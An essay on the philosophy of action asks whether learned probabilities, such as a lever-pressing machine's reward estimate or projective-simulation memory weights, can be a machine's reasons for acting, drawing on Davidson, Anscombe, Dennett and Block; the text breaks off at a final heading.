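# Can learned probabilities be a machine's reasons for acting?

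## What are reasons for acting, and what are learned transition probabilities?

Philosophers of action study what it is to do something for a reason, as opposed to twitching or falling over. Machine learning researchers build systems that learn from experience how likely one thing is to follow another. When such a probability helps determine what a machine does, we can cite it to explain why the machine did it. Whether that explanation gives the machine's reason, or just one of the causes of its behaviour, depends on what a reason is and on which probability we mean.

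Suppose a simple learning machine can press a lever or wait. Food followed eight of its first ten presses, so it now stores 0.8 as the probability that a press brings food, and it presses again. Is the 0.8 its reason for pressing?

### Kinds of reason

In ordinary speech, "reason" can mean several things. Suppose a student oversleeps and misses a lecture. Her oversleeping explains her absence, but she was asleep and did not act on it, so it is a merely explanatory reason. When she keeps oversleeping, she goes to her doctor. The oversleeping is now her motivating reason, because she takes it to count in favour of going and acts on it. A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action, whatever the agent thinks. If she has been oversleeping because a flatmate switches off her alarm, the oversleeping is still her motivating reason for seeing the doctor, but it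 is hardly a normative one, since a doctor can't help with that.

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, uses the missed lecture and the visit to the doctor to frame the open question about machines, which is whether a robot can act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour its action. There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, and anyone who knows its programming and surroundings can give them. So the 0.8 can easily be an explanatory reason. If changing the number changes the pressing, the number helps to explain it, just as a thermostat's setting helps to explain why the heating came on.

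Calling the good odds of food a normative reason for the machine to press assumes that the machine can have normative reasons. On the standard picture, as Watkins describes it in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, only agents have them. Anyone who holds that picture has to decide whether the machine is an agent before deciding whether anything counts in favour of its pressing.

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a motivating reason is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* discusses Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has betrayed him. His belief explains the killing, but he acts on the supposed betrayal, and his own state of mind does not come into his deliberations. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that it must be possible to act for a good reason and that good reasons are facts about the world, so a motivating reason must be the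 sort of thing that could be a fact, which a mental state is not. *Can affordances be reasons* (2023) illustrates the same dispute with a person heading to the fridge. One side says the person's reason is a desire for a drink plus a belief that there is one inside, and the other says it is simply the fact that there is a drink in the fridge.

For the lever machine, the stored 0.8 corresponds to Othello's believing, and the frequent arrival of food corresponds to what he believes. If Dancy is right, the machine's reason is that pressing usually brings food, and it is imprecise to call the 0.8 itself the reason. This account requires the number to represent something about the lever, because a number that represents nothing gives the machine no consideration to act on.

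### Davidson and Anscombe

Most philosophers of action start from Donald Davidson's account in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), now the opening essay of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On this account, an agent's primary reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson calls the attitude a "pro attitude". It can be a moral principle, a taste or a passing urge, and the agent need not judge the action worth doing. Davidson's example is a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it a good idea.

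An agent can have a reason for an action under one description but not under another. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These describe a single action, but his wanting the light on gives his reason for flipping the switch and no reason for alerting the prowler. Likewise, the lever machine wears out a spring every time it presses the lever. If its only relevant attitude concerns food, it may have a reason for pressing the lever but none for wearing out the spring.

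Davidson's second claim is that the primary reason causes the action. He needs this claim because a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. Similarly, a machine could write 0.8 to a log file that its controller never reads, while a timer triggers its presses. The machine stores the number and presses, but it does not press because of the number. On Davidson's view this "because" is the ordinary causal one, so an experimenter can test for it in a machine by overwriting the 0.8 and seeing whether the presses change.

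But causing an action is not enough to make something a reason for it. Suppose computing with the 0.8 heats a chip, and the heat warps a strut that happens to push the lever down. The number has caused the press, but nobody would call it a reason for pressing. Davidson's followers therefore say that the belief and the attitude must cause the action "in the right way", but philosophers have found it hard to say what that way is.

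Elizabeth Anscombe thought this difficulty fatal to causal accounts, and her own starts somewhere else. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. The definition sounds circular, and she knew of the danger. Much of the work therefore goes into saying when the question fails to apply. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, lists three cases:

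- The agent did not know that she was doing it. Singh imagines a man spraying his lawn with what he takes to be weed killer. Asked why he is spraying grass killer on it, he can only say that he had no idea he was.
- The movement was involuntary, like the jerk that a body sometimes gives on the edge of sleep.
- The answer gives evidence that the action will happen, or a mere cause of it, and shows nothing worthwhile in doing it.

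"For no particular reason" does not belong on the list, because the question "Why?" still applies. Anscombe compares it to answering "None" when someone asks how much money is in your pocket. She adds that if people only ever answered "For no particular reason", there would be no such thing as intentional action.

The case of evidence matters most for learned probabilities. If a machine presses a lever nine times in ten, that is a good basis for predicting that it will press next time, but it shows nothing in favour of pressing. The fact that pressing usually brings food is also a probability, but it has the form of a reason because it does show something in favour of pressing.

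On Singh's reading, Anscombe holds that reasons are not causes. They make sense of an action from the agent's point of view, and she does not think this kind of explanation reduces to a causal one. Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes an action and fits it into a pattern, but he replied that many patterns may fit, and only a causal connection picks out the reason the agent acted on. The case of the machine with the unread log file seems to support Davidson, since pressing for food makes sense of what that machine does but is the wrong explanation. Anscombe's account also sets a standard that the lever machine would have difficulty meeting, because she thinks people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. She did not reserve intention for creatures that can answer questions, though, and her book discusses intention in animals. Daniel Dennett's intentional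 stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, requires less than either Anscombe's or Davidson's account.

### Where the 0.8 comes from

The lever machine is a minimal case of reinforcement learning, which is training in which a system changes how it chooses actions in response to the rewards that follow them. Haas sets out the standard vocabulary in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. An agent interacts with an environment, which at each moment is in some state, such as "lever ready, tray empty". The agent takes an action, here pressing or waiting, and receives a reward, a number that measures how desirable the result was. Its objective is to collect as much reward as it can over time. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions in each state, and it can be probabilistic, such as "when the lever is ready,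 press with probability 0.9".

The world transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that the environment moves from the current state s to the next state s′ when the agent takes action a. For the lever, it is the chance of reaching "food in the tray" after pressing in the state "lever ready".

No one hands the machine this probability, but it can estimate it by counting:

estimate of P(s′ | s, a) = (times s′ followed a in s) ÷ (times the agent took a in s)

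If eight of ten presses deliver food, the estimate is 8/10, or 0.8. If the eleventh press brings nothing, the estimate drops to 8/11, about 0.73, and if it brings food, it rises to 9/11, about 0.82. The estimate can be badly off. A lever that delivers food 60% of the time has about a 12% chance of delivering it exactly eight times in ten presses, which would lead the machine to estimate 0.8 instead of 0.6. One of the better reasons for comparing the estimate to a belief is that it is about something outside the machine, it can be wrong about that thing, and further evidence tends to correct it.

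### What a probability leaves out

So far nothing favours pressing. Suppose food is worth 1 to the machine, the effort of each press is worth −0.3, and waiting is worth 0. If the probability of food is 0.8, pressing is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.5 on average, which is better than waiting. If it is 0.2, pressing is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 = −0.1, so waiting is better. At a probability of 0.3, the two are worth the same.

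If the probability stays at 0.8 but the food is worth only 0.3, pressing has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.06, and the machine should not press the lever. If the food is poisoned, the same probability counts strongly against pressing. So the probability can supply at most the belief in a Davidsonian reason, and the desire has to come from something else.

This is easy to miss because people rarely state both halves of a reason. Davidson notes that a sailor who says he is easing the jib to stop the main from backing does not need to add that he wants to stop it. Similarly, "It pressed because food was 80% likely" sounds complete because the listener assumes that the machine wants food. That assumption is usually safe for a person, but for a machine it is part of what has to be shown.

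Reward is the obvious candidate for the missing half, and Haas describes two ways to connect it to desire. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward. Haas prefers a wider theory, on which an organism desires something when it unconsciously attributes reward or expected value to it. Expected value is the total future reward expected from a state or action under a given policy. The wider theory is meant to cover things that an agent wants only as a means, such as grinding coffee beans to make coffee. In the lever case, the 1 for food would be the desire for food, and the 0.5 for pressing would be the derived desire to press.

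There are two problems. First, Haas is writing about organisms, and notes that in machine learning the researcher designs the reward to tell the system what the researcher wants it to achieve. A critic could fairly say that the desire is the researcher's. Second, the 0.5 already reflects the 0.8. Model-based machines consult predicted outcomes when choosing, but model-free machines store only the 0.5. In a model-free machine, it is no longer obvious where the belief is.

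Desires can also be written as probabilities, so the claim that a probability supplies only the belief half needs qualifying. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) write them this way in *Active Inference*, with Davidson's account explicitly in mind. Active inference is a framework from theoretical neurobiology in which an agent selects actions by comparing predicted outcomes with preferred ones, while also trying to reduce its uncertainty. The agent's beliefs are probabilities over hidden states of the world. Its desires are a separate set of probabilities over observations, with higher probabilities for more desired observations. If value is the natural logarithm of the preference probability, food worth 1 more than an empty tray has a preference probability of about 0.73, against 0.27 for no food.

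That 0.73 is still not a forecast, because if the lever breaks and food stops coming, the 0.8 ought to fall, while the 0.73 ought to stay the same and lead the machine to look for food elsewhere. A number is belief-like or desire-like because of how it responds to evidence and how it affects action, and that difference remains when both are written as probabilities. Wilson and colleagues claim that such agents act intentionally in Davidson's sense because the two parts are built into the design. The design does guarantee two quantities that play the right roles in the calculation, but it leaves open the original philosophical question of whether playing those roles is enough for having a belief and a desire.

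### Probabilities about the world and probabilities in memory

The phrase "transition probability" has another use, and the two are easy to confuse. Some learning machines keep a network of memory items, and a memory transition probability is the probability that one item activates another on the way from perception to action. The main example is projective simulation, a learning model in which action results from a random walk through such a network. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (2011) makes the probability of each step depend on weights attached to the links between items, and *Modelling collective motion based on the principle of agency* (2017) gives the simplest rule for learning them. Every link has a weight of at least 1. The chance of following a link is its weight divided by the total weight of all links leaving the same item. When the machine receives a reward,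 it adds the size of the reward to the weights of the links it just used.

We can apply that rule to the lever history, ignoring the downside of pressing. The item "lever" has one link to "press" and one to "wait", both with a starting weight of 1. Eight presses bring a reward of 1 each, which raises the weight of "press" to 9. The two unrewarded presses add nothing. The chance of passing from "lever" to "press" is now 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

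The same ten presses produced an estimate of 0.8 for the lever and a memory link of 0.9, which measure different things. If food had followed only eight presses out of eighty, the estimate would be 0.1, but the link would still be 0.9, because the rule doesn't record failures. A single reward of size 8 would also have produced 0.9. The link therefore doesn't show how often the food came or how much it was worth, since the rule adds both into one weight. In a memory this small, the 0.9 is the machine's policy for the lever. It describes what the machine tends to do, so citing it in answer to "Why?" gives evidence, in Anscombe's sense, that a press is coming.

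The machine's estimate of a world transition probability looks like a belief. A memory transition probability looks more like a tendency to pass from one thought to the next, and a tendency is not true or false of the lever. The contrast is less sharp in larger networks, where the walk can pass through remembered or even invented situations before it reaches an action, and where a step from "lever" to "food" might come to track something real. But the case for calling the 0.8 estimate part of a reason rests on its being about the lever, and that case does not carry over to the 0.9 memory probability, so the answer may differ between the two.

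## When does Dennett say we may treat a machine as having reasons?

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, would ask how well we can predict a machine's behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and desires before deciding whether a 0.8 stored inside it is a belief. If we can predict much of its behaviour this way, then on his account the machine does have beliefs and desires, which are what reasons consist of in Davidson's view.

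### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers someone playing against a chess computer who wants to predict its next move. From the physical stance, she would work out the move from the state of every component and the laws of nature. This works in principle, but there are far too many components to track. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a flooded computer won't respond.

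From the design stance, she would ignore the physical details and follow the program, assuming that every part does its job. The parts can be as large as a strategy generator or as small as a transistor. But even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict this way.

From the intentional stance, she asks what move would be best for something that wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, and she expects that move. She now assumes that the program is well designed as well as that the machine works, so any weakness in the program can make her wrong. She can still rule out many legal moves. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimates that perhaps half a dozen in a typical position have any merit.

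These stances don't exclude one another. An opponent can use the intentional stance on the same computer that its programmer treats from the design stance and its repairer from the physical stance.

The computer must be able to use the information that the player attributes to it to choose its moves. Dennett gives the example of a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. In one sense he possesses the information in it, but that doesn't help anyone predict what he does. The machine with the unread log file is in the same position.

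In 1971 Dennett did not claim that the chess computer really has beliefs. He was happy to call them "belief-analogues", since the name makes no difference to the predictions. By 1981 he was claiming that anything whose behavior we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

### The steps of the strategy

Dennett sets out the intentional strategy as a procedure:

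1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs.

A system ought to believe what a well-designed system in its position would believe. This "ought", which appears in the second and third steps, isn't moral. As a working rule, Dennett attributes to the system belief in all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For people and animals, the basic desires include survival, food and the absence of pain. The interpreter first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate when the system makes mistakes.

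A mouse sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We attribute to it beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to get the cheese and avoid the cat. Without knowing anything about its brain or training, we can predict from these beliefs and desires that it will go for the cheese.

The lever machine from earlier is just as easy to interpret. Food followed eight of its ten presses, so it ought to believe that pressing usually brings food. If we also suppose that it wants food more than it minds the effort, we predict that it will press.

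A false belief needs a special explanation of how the system acquired it, and that explanation consists mostly of other beliefs that are true. For instance, a lucky run can lead the machine to overestimate the lever's success rate only because the machine correctly recorded the results of its ten presses.

### What it takes to be a true believer

Dennett defines a true believer as a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". He adds that all there is to believing something is that the belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of the system. He doesn't require consciousness, language or a biological body.

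This definition excludes objects whose behaviour we can predict equally well without the strategy, though at first it seems to include everything. Dennett suggests that the lectern in his lecture room might believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But we already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. The lectern is not a believer, because the strategy gives us no new predictive power.

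A thermostat is harder to exclude, because we can correctly predict that it will turn off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. Dennett accepts this as a limiting case of belief, but thinks "the room is warm enough" credits the thermostat with too much. It has no concept of heat or a boiler, and the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it believes that some unspecified thing is too high or too low.

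Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. Engineers give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear for complaints, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also learns to buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and so makes it more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about heat and about this room. Dennett sees no "magic moment" between the thermostat and us when real belief begins.

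Jonathan Bennett, who describes himself as being in Dennett's camp, argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) that we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal qualifies if it gets food in many different ways, in response to many different signs, and the only thing its actions share is that they tend to get it food. An animal that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical does not qualify, because a single stimulus and a single movement cover every case. Thermostats also fail this test. Bennett's refinement is useful because it states what an interpreter gains by talking of beliefs.

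One objection to this view is that it seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to attribute beliefs to it, and a sufficiently clever physicist wouldn't need to attribute any to us. Dennett discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's version of this objection, in which Martians can predict everything humans do from the motions of particles.

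Suppose these Martians predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed that order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have carried on in much the same way. If the Martians don't see what these possible events have in common, they miss a real pattern. Dennett thinks we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

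### Patterns that tolerate error

Predictions from the intentional stance are often wrong in their details. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains how a description can be wrong about many details and still describe something real.

Dennett prints a rectangle of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, making five black bars. He then prints more copies with different amounts of random error. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. When the bars are fairly clear, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

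We can calculate how much the noise costs. If errors flip each dot with probability q, the best code needs on average about 900 × H(q) bits to specify the flipped dots, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

For q = 1%, this is about 73 bits. For q = 25%, it is about 730 bits, which still saves some if the rule for the bars is short. For q = 50%, it is the full 900 bits, and the bars can no longer be distinguished from the noise.

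Often we don't need an exact copy, so we can leave out the list of exceptions and send "bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong". Someone who bets on each dot using only the bars will lose about one bet in four, but at even odds she will still get rich. Another gambler might find some order in the errors and win more often, but would have to calculate more. Both patterns are real in Dennett's sense, and which one is worth using depends on how much time the gambler has and how much a mistake costs.

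Dennett then returns to the chess computer, but builds it inside the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off in steps. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly.

In principle, moving shapes in the grid can make up a general-purpose computer, and that computer can play chess. An observer who recognises that it is playing chess can predict its next move by looking for a good move. Otherwise she has to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Her shortcut fails if the program plays badly or if a stray shape crashes into the machinery. But it saves a vast amount of work, as does attributing beliefs and desires to people. Most of us can predict that a man will duck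 if we throw a brick at him, which nobody can do by tracing the light from the brick through his nervous system.

### Reasons that nothing represents

A bird that pretends to have a broken wing can draw a predator away from its nest. The behaviour has a good reason, but neither the bird nor its ancestors needed to know it, because birds that behaved this way left more surviving young. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale, meaning one that explains why something has its design even though nothing represents that reason.

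Dennett pairs this idea with "competence without comprehension" in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). His favourite example, according to Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017), is the Australian cathedral termite, which builds mounds that regulate the colony's temperature and gases without knowing that the mounds do this. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett credits Alan Turing with the same insight about machines, that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is.

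People also act on free-floating rationales. According to a review of the 2017 book in The New York Review of Books, we do most things, such as digesting a meal or moving the right muscles to grasp a doorknob, for reasons that are not our reasons.

These ideas make Dennett's position stricter than his remarks about thermostats suggest. In his 2017 book, he advises against attributing comprehension to a system when we can explain its competence without it. So a successful prediction from the intentional stance can leave open whether the system represents the reason for its behaviour or the reason belongs only to the process that shaped the system.

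The blog post *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (2015) argues that free-floating rationales are redundant, because once we know the pattern of behaviour and its evolutionary history, adding a rationale doesn't help us predict anything more. This seems right if we already know the full history. But biologists usually have to reconstruct it, and the rationale can help them decide where to look. For example, if the broken-wing act exists because it protects nests from predators, it should tend to disappear in populations that have lived without predators for long enough.

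### Which kind of reason does the lever machine have?

Dennett discusses a rat in almost the same position as the lever machine. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained rats to press a bar for food and hoped to describe the result without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett replies that Skinner's predictions work because the rat wants food and believes, on good evidence, that pressing the bar will bring it. The rat's belief and desire are easy to overlook because there is only one sensible thing for it to do in Skinner's box.

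Dennett imagines training a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, then moving the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had only learned a sequence of movements, it would poke its nose into empty air, but we expect it to take a fifth step. The lever machine can only press or wait. It has no equivalent of the fifth step, so we lack much of the evidence that supports attributing reasons to the mouse.

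Now suppose the lever stops delivering food after the first ten presses. Something that wants food and has good access to the evidence should eventually stop pressing. Whether the machine stops depends on which kind of probability controls it.

At the earlier values for food and effort, the machine that estimates how often pressing brings food should press as long as its estimate is above 0.3. After 16 failures in a row, the estimate is 8/26, or about 0.31, and the machine presses again. After the 17th, the estimate is 8/27, or just under 0.30, and the machine stops.

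In the machine with only a memory link from "lever" to "press", failures don't weaken the link. It stays at 0.9, so the machine still presses nine times in ten after a thousand empty presses. An interpreter could insist that the machine believes the lever still works, but that belief would contradict all the evidence from the machine's experience, and she would be attributing it only to fit the behaviour, as with the lectern.

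So Dennett's account treats the two machines differently. The memory machine's pressing has a free-floating rationale. Pressing brought food, and reward strengthened the tendency to press, but nothing in the machine represents the connection between pressing and food. Dennett (1974) compares natural selection to the Law of Effect, the principle that reward strengthens the behaviour it follows. He argues that both can explain behaviour that suits its circumstances without assuming the intelligence that needs explaining. The rationale explains why the machine tends to press, but the machine does not take that rationale into account when it presses.

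The estimating machine more plausibly has a motivating reason. It stores a number that changes with the evidence about the lever, and it presses or waits depending on that number. By Dennett's standards, the number represents something because it helps regulate behaviour in this way.

But the machine has a reason only in the sense that a thermostat does. Its calculations would be the same if we connected it to a button that dispenses coins, so little about its organisation makes the number concern food in particular. (Dennett thinks a system's history also helps determine what its states are about.) Bennett would probably not grant the machine even this kind of reason, because one kind of input, one kind of movement and a simple formula explain everything it does.

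The machine's ends are also not its own. Its designers decided that food adds 1 and effort subtracts 0.3, and it can't reconsider either number. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett argues that artificial agents can acquire reasons of their own as their designers hand over control to them. The designers of the estimating machine have handed over very little. They let it find out whether pressing is worthwhile, but only by a standard they set. Dennett later made a similar complaint about Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In a passage that Strasser and Wilby quote in *The AI-Stance*, he says that Watson differs from ordinary people in lacking practical reason, meaning intelligence used to pursue "diverse and shifting and self-generated ends".

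### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that holds a conversation without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. We could predict its answers very well by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but Block thinks the only intelligence involved is the programmers'. If he is right, being predictable from the intentional stance is not enough for having beliefs.

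The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Even if the person had only ten things to say at each turn, there would be 10⁵⁰ different fifty-turn conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett calls this growth combinatorial explosion, and he thinks brains must avoid it by using compact principles that they can extend to new cases. He therefore believes his criterion severely limits what a real believer can be like inside, even though it concerns only behaviour.

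This reply helps us decide what to conclude about systems we might actually meet, but I don't think it fully answers Block. Dennett also says that being predictable in this way is *all there is* to being a believer, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to cast doubt on a claim like that. The reply also doesn't help with very small systems. A table of everything the lever machine might do in its first ten presses would fit on a few sheets of paper, so predicting the machine's behavior well gives us almost no evidence about whether it calculates the answer or looks it up.

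### Are the beliefs just useful fictions?

Another common complaint is that Dennett treats beliefs as merely a convenient way of talking. He had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and he reports that critics attacked the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity are useful but strictly false simplifications, while Fred Dretske thought they are perfectly real.

Dennett argues that beliefs are real in the same way as a pattern of bars among noisy dots, because someone who bets on the pattern does better than chance. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in human affairs, but he remarks that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. More contentiously, he also argues that finding a predictive pattern means finding a causal power.

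Dennett rejects the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that a belief must be a separate item in the head. He thinks the pattern in someone's behaviour could be real even if there were no similar pattern in the brain. Whether there is one is a further empirical question.

Dennett's position would mean that there is sometimes no fact about what a person's reasons were. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella over many years. Their interpretations mostly agree and are equally reliable overall, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Even if she does, Dennett says, Jones may be entitled to count this as one of his expected errors, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts what she will order for dinner. There may be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs, and many people will find that hard to accept about Ella.

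Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist version of Dennett's view. He argues that when a physical system really has a given pattern, a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. The estimating machine does well on this test, because a single division turns its stored counts of 8 rewards and 10 presses into "food follows 80% of presses". A lectern does badly, because a program that interpreted it as having a rich set of opinions about the civilised world would have to supply all the opinions itself.

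### Do learning machines need a stance of their own?

Strasser and Wilby argue that neither the design stance nor the intentional stance suits artificial systems that interact with people socially. The design stance leaves out the rational patterns these systems follow within their domain. But those patterns stop at the edge of the domain, so the intentional stance attributes too much to the systems. Many people also assume that anything that acts intentionally is morally responsible, and it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down in the middle of an important task.

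They therefore propose an "AI-stance", in which we treat the machine as fully rational about means but not at all about ends. It may be better than its human partner at finding a way to reach a goal, but it can't evaluate the goal or replace it. Their reason is that designers or users specify a machine's objective.

Dennett's framework can already accommodate most of this. He called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" in 1971, and his strategy has always been to attribute only the goals and information that the system ought to have. An interpreter who knows that a machine has a fixed goal and a narrow domain can include that in her predictions. Strasser and Wilby themselves note that Dennett deals with moral responsibility under a "personal stance", which is separate from the intentional stance.

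Still, whatever we call the stance, their distinction between means and ends helps with learning machines, because it lets us say that the estimating machine has a very simple reason for pressing rather than waiting but no reason for wanting food. A person asked why she wants food will soon run out of answers too, and Dennett says that mentioning a basic desire normally ends the "Why?" questions. But she can skip a meal because she has decided that something else matters more, while nothing the machine learns about the lever will change what food is worth to it.

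## Can the weights in a learning machine's memory be its reasons?

A lever machine that chooses by a memory link is a poor candidate for having reasons, because its memory holds one percept, two actions and nothing in between. Projective simulation, a model the physicist Hans Briegel developed with Gemma De las Cuevas, allows much larger memories. Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller argue that the items a machine passes through in such a memory on the way to an action are considerations, and that these considerations explain why it acted.

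### How projective simulation works

The memory is a network of clips joined by one-way links. A clip is one remembered item, such as seeing a red ball or kicking it, and each link has a weight. In a single round:

1. The machine perceives something, which activates the matching clip.
2. The activation hops at random along one of the links leaving that clip, and keeps hopping from clip to clip.
3. When the activation reaches a clip for an action, the walk normally ends and the machine performs that action.
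4. The environment returns a reward, which can be zero, and the machine adjusts its weights.

As in the lever machine's memory, the chance of following a link is its weight divided by the total weight of all links leaving the same clip. Mautner, Makmal and colleagues (2015), in *Projective simulation for classical learning agents*, give a learning rule that also lets the machine forget. After each round, every link that the walk used gets a new weight:

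new h = h − γ(h − 1) + λ

Here h is the link's old weight, λ is the reward and γ is a forgetting rate between 0 and 1. The other links follow the same formula without λ.

Suppose a clip has two outgoing links, each with a starting weight of 1. The machine follows each link with probability 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. It follows one of them, acts and receives a reward of 1. With no forgetting, the weight of that link becomes 2, so the machine will follow it next time with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. A second reward would raise this to 3/4.

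Forgetting pulls every weight back towards 1. If γ is 0.1 and the next round brings no reward, the weight of 2 falls to 2 − 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 1.9, and the probability falls from 0.667 to 0.655.

The lever machine's link never weakened because its rule had no forgetting. If γ were 0.02, a hundred unrewarded presses would reduce the weight for pressing from 9 to about 2.1, and the chance of pressing from 0.9 to about 0.67. But a link used without reward shrinks by the same formula as an unused link, so this isn't quite learning from failure. The weight would have fallen just as far if the machine had spent those hundred rounds in a room with no lever, whereas an estimate of how often pressing brings food would not have changed. The chance of pressing also never drops below 1/2 unless waiting brings a reward, because forgetting can't take a weight below 1.

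### The invasion game

*Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* illustrates learning with a game between an attacker and a defending robot that face each other at one of a row of doors. The attacker shows an arrow, disappears, and reappears at the next door to the left or right. If the defender has moved to the same door, it blocks the attacker and receives a reward of 1. The defender can tell the arrows apart, but at first it has no information about what they mean.

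Each arrow has a clip with links to "move left" and "move right". Every link starts with a weight of 1, so an untrained defender blocks half the attacks. Mautner and colleagues track learning by running at least 10,000 defenders and measuring the share that block the attacker in each round. Without forgetting, this share climbs towards 100%. With forgetting, it levels off at a lower value, because the defenders keep losing some of what they have learned.

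Forgetting is useful when the world changes. In one simulation, the attacker reversed the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds, and the defenders that forgot least took longest to adapt. Suppose a defender that never forgets has earned 20 rewards for moving right after a right arrow. Its weights for right and left are 21 and 1, so it moves right with probability 21/22. Once the meaning reverses, it needs about 96 more encounters with that arrow, on average, to become as likely to move left as right. A machine that counted where the attacker went after each arrow would reach the same point in about 24, because it would learn from its wrong moves too.

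As an optional feature of the model, each link from a percept to an action can carry a tag that records whether the link's last use brought a reward. If the walk reaches an action whose link has no positive tag, the machine can restart the walk instead of acting, up to a limit of R walks in total. If the defender picks the right action with probability p on each walk and its tags are correct, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ. With p = 2/3 and two walks, this is 8/9.

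These tags look more like reasons than the weights do. A tag records that a move worked last time, and a single failure is enough to change it.

Clips can also help a machine respond to something new. In another simulation, the defenders learned the meaning of red arrows, and then the attacker switched to blue ones. Some defenders had links between clips for arrows of the same shape, so a blue arrow could activate the memory of the matching red arrow, and then the move that had worked for it. These defenders learned faster than those without the links. But if the links between arrows grew too strong, activation could bounce between the red and blue clips for so long that the defender missed its chance to block.

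### Clips as considerations

Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, want to show that free agency is possible in a world where the future is open. They use "free agency" to mean something less than free will. If a cat sheds hair on the carpet, her owner might brush her or change her diet, but if she sits on his keyboard to get attention, he might try to teach her not to. He treats the sitting as something she does, although he doesn't think she is morally to blame for it. People, cats and crows are free agents in this sense, and some future machines might be too.

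A free agent must make a causal difference to what happens and be able to respond to the same situation in more than one way, which rules out thermostats. It must vary its behaviour flexibly and learn from the results, which rules out lottery machines. Its behaviour must also make sense for it. Müller and Briegel admit that this last condition is vague, especially for artefacts, because it is hard to say what is good for them. They therefore offer a sufficient test, by which an agent that meets the other conditions also meets this one if it acts on its own reasons or considerations and develops them in a meaningful way over time.

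They argue that a projective simulation agent passes this test. They call the content of its clips "considerations", a word they chose because it doesn't suggest that the agent consciously interprets or reflects on them. When activation passes through several clips and ends in an action, that sequence of clips is the series of considerations that led to the action. These considerations are the agent's own because its past actions and rewards shaped the network. The agent can also add clips for things it has never experienced. In a two-dimensional version of the invasion game, a defender that often activates both "right" and "up" after the same symbol can merge them into a diagonal move, which it will use more often if the move brings rewards.

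On this account, the agent's reason is whatever the clip is about, not the weights. The weights determine how readily that clip comes up and leads to an action. We talk about people in much the same way. If we asked a woman why she was going home early when it looked like rain, she would mention the clouds, not how easily clouds make her think of going home.

### The cat at the desk

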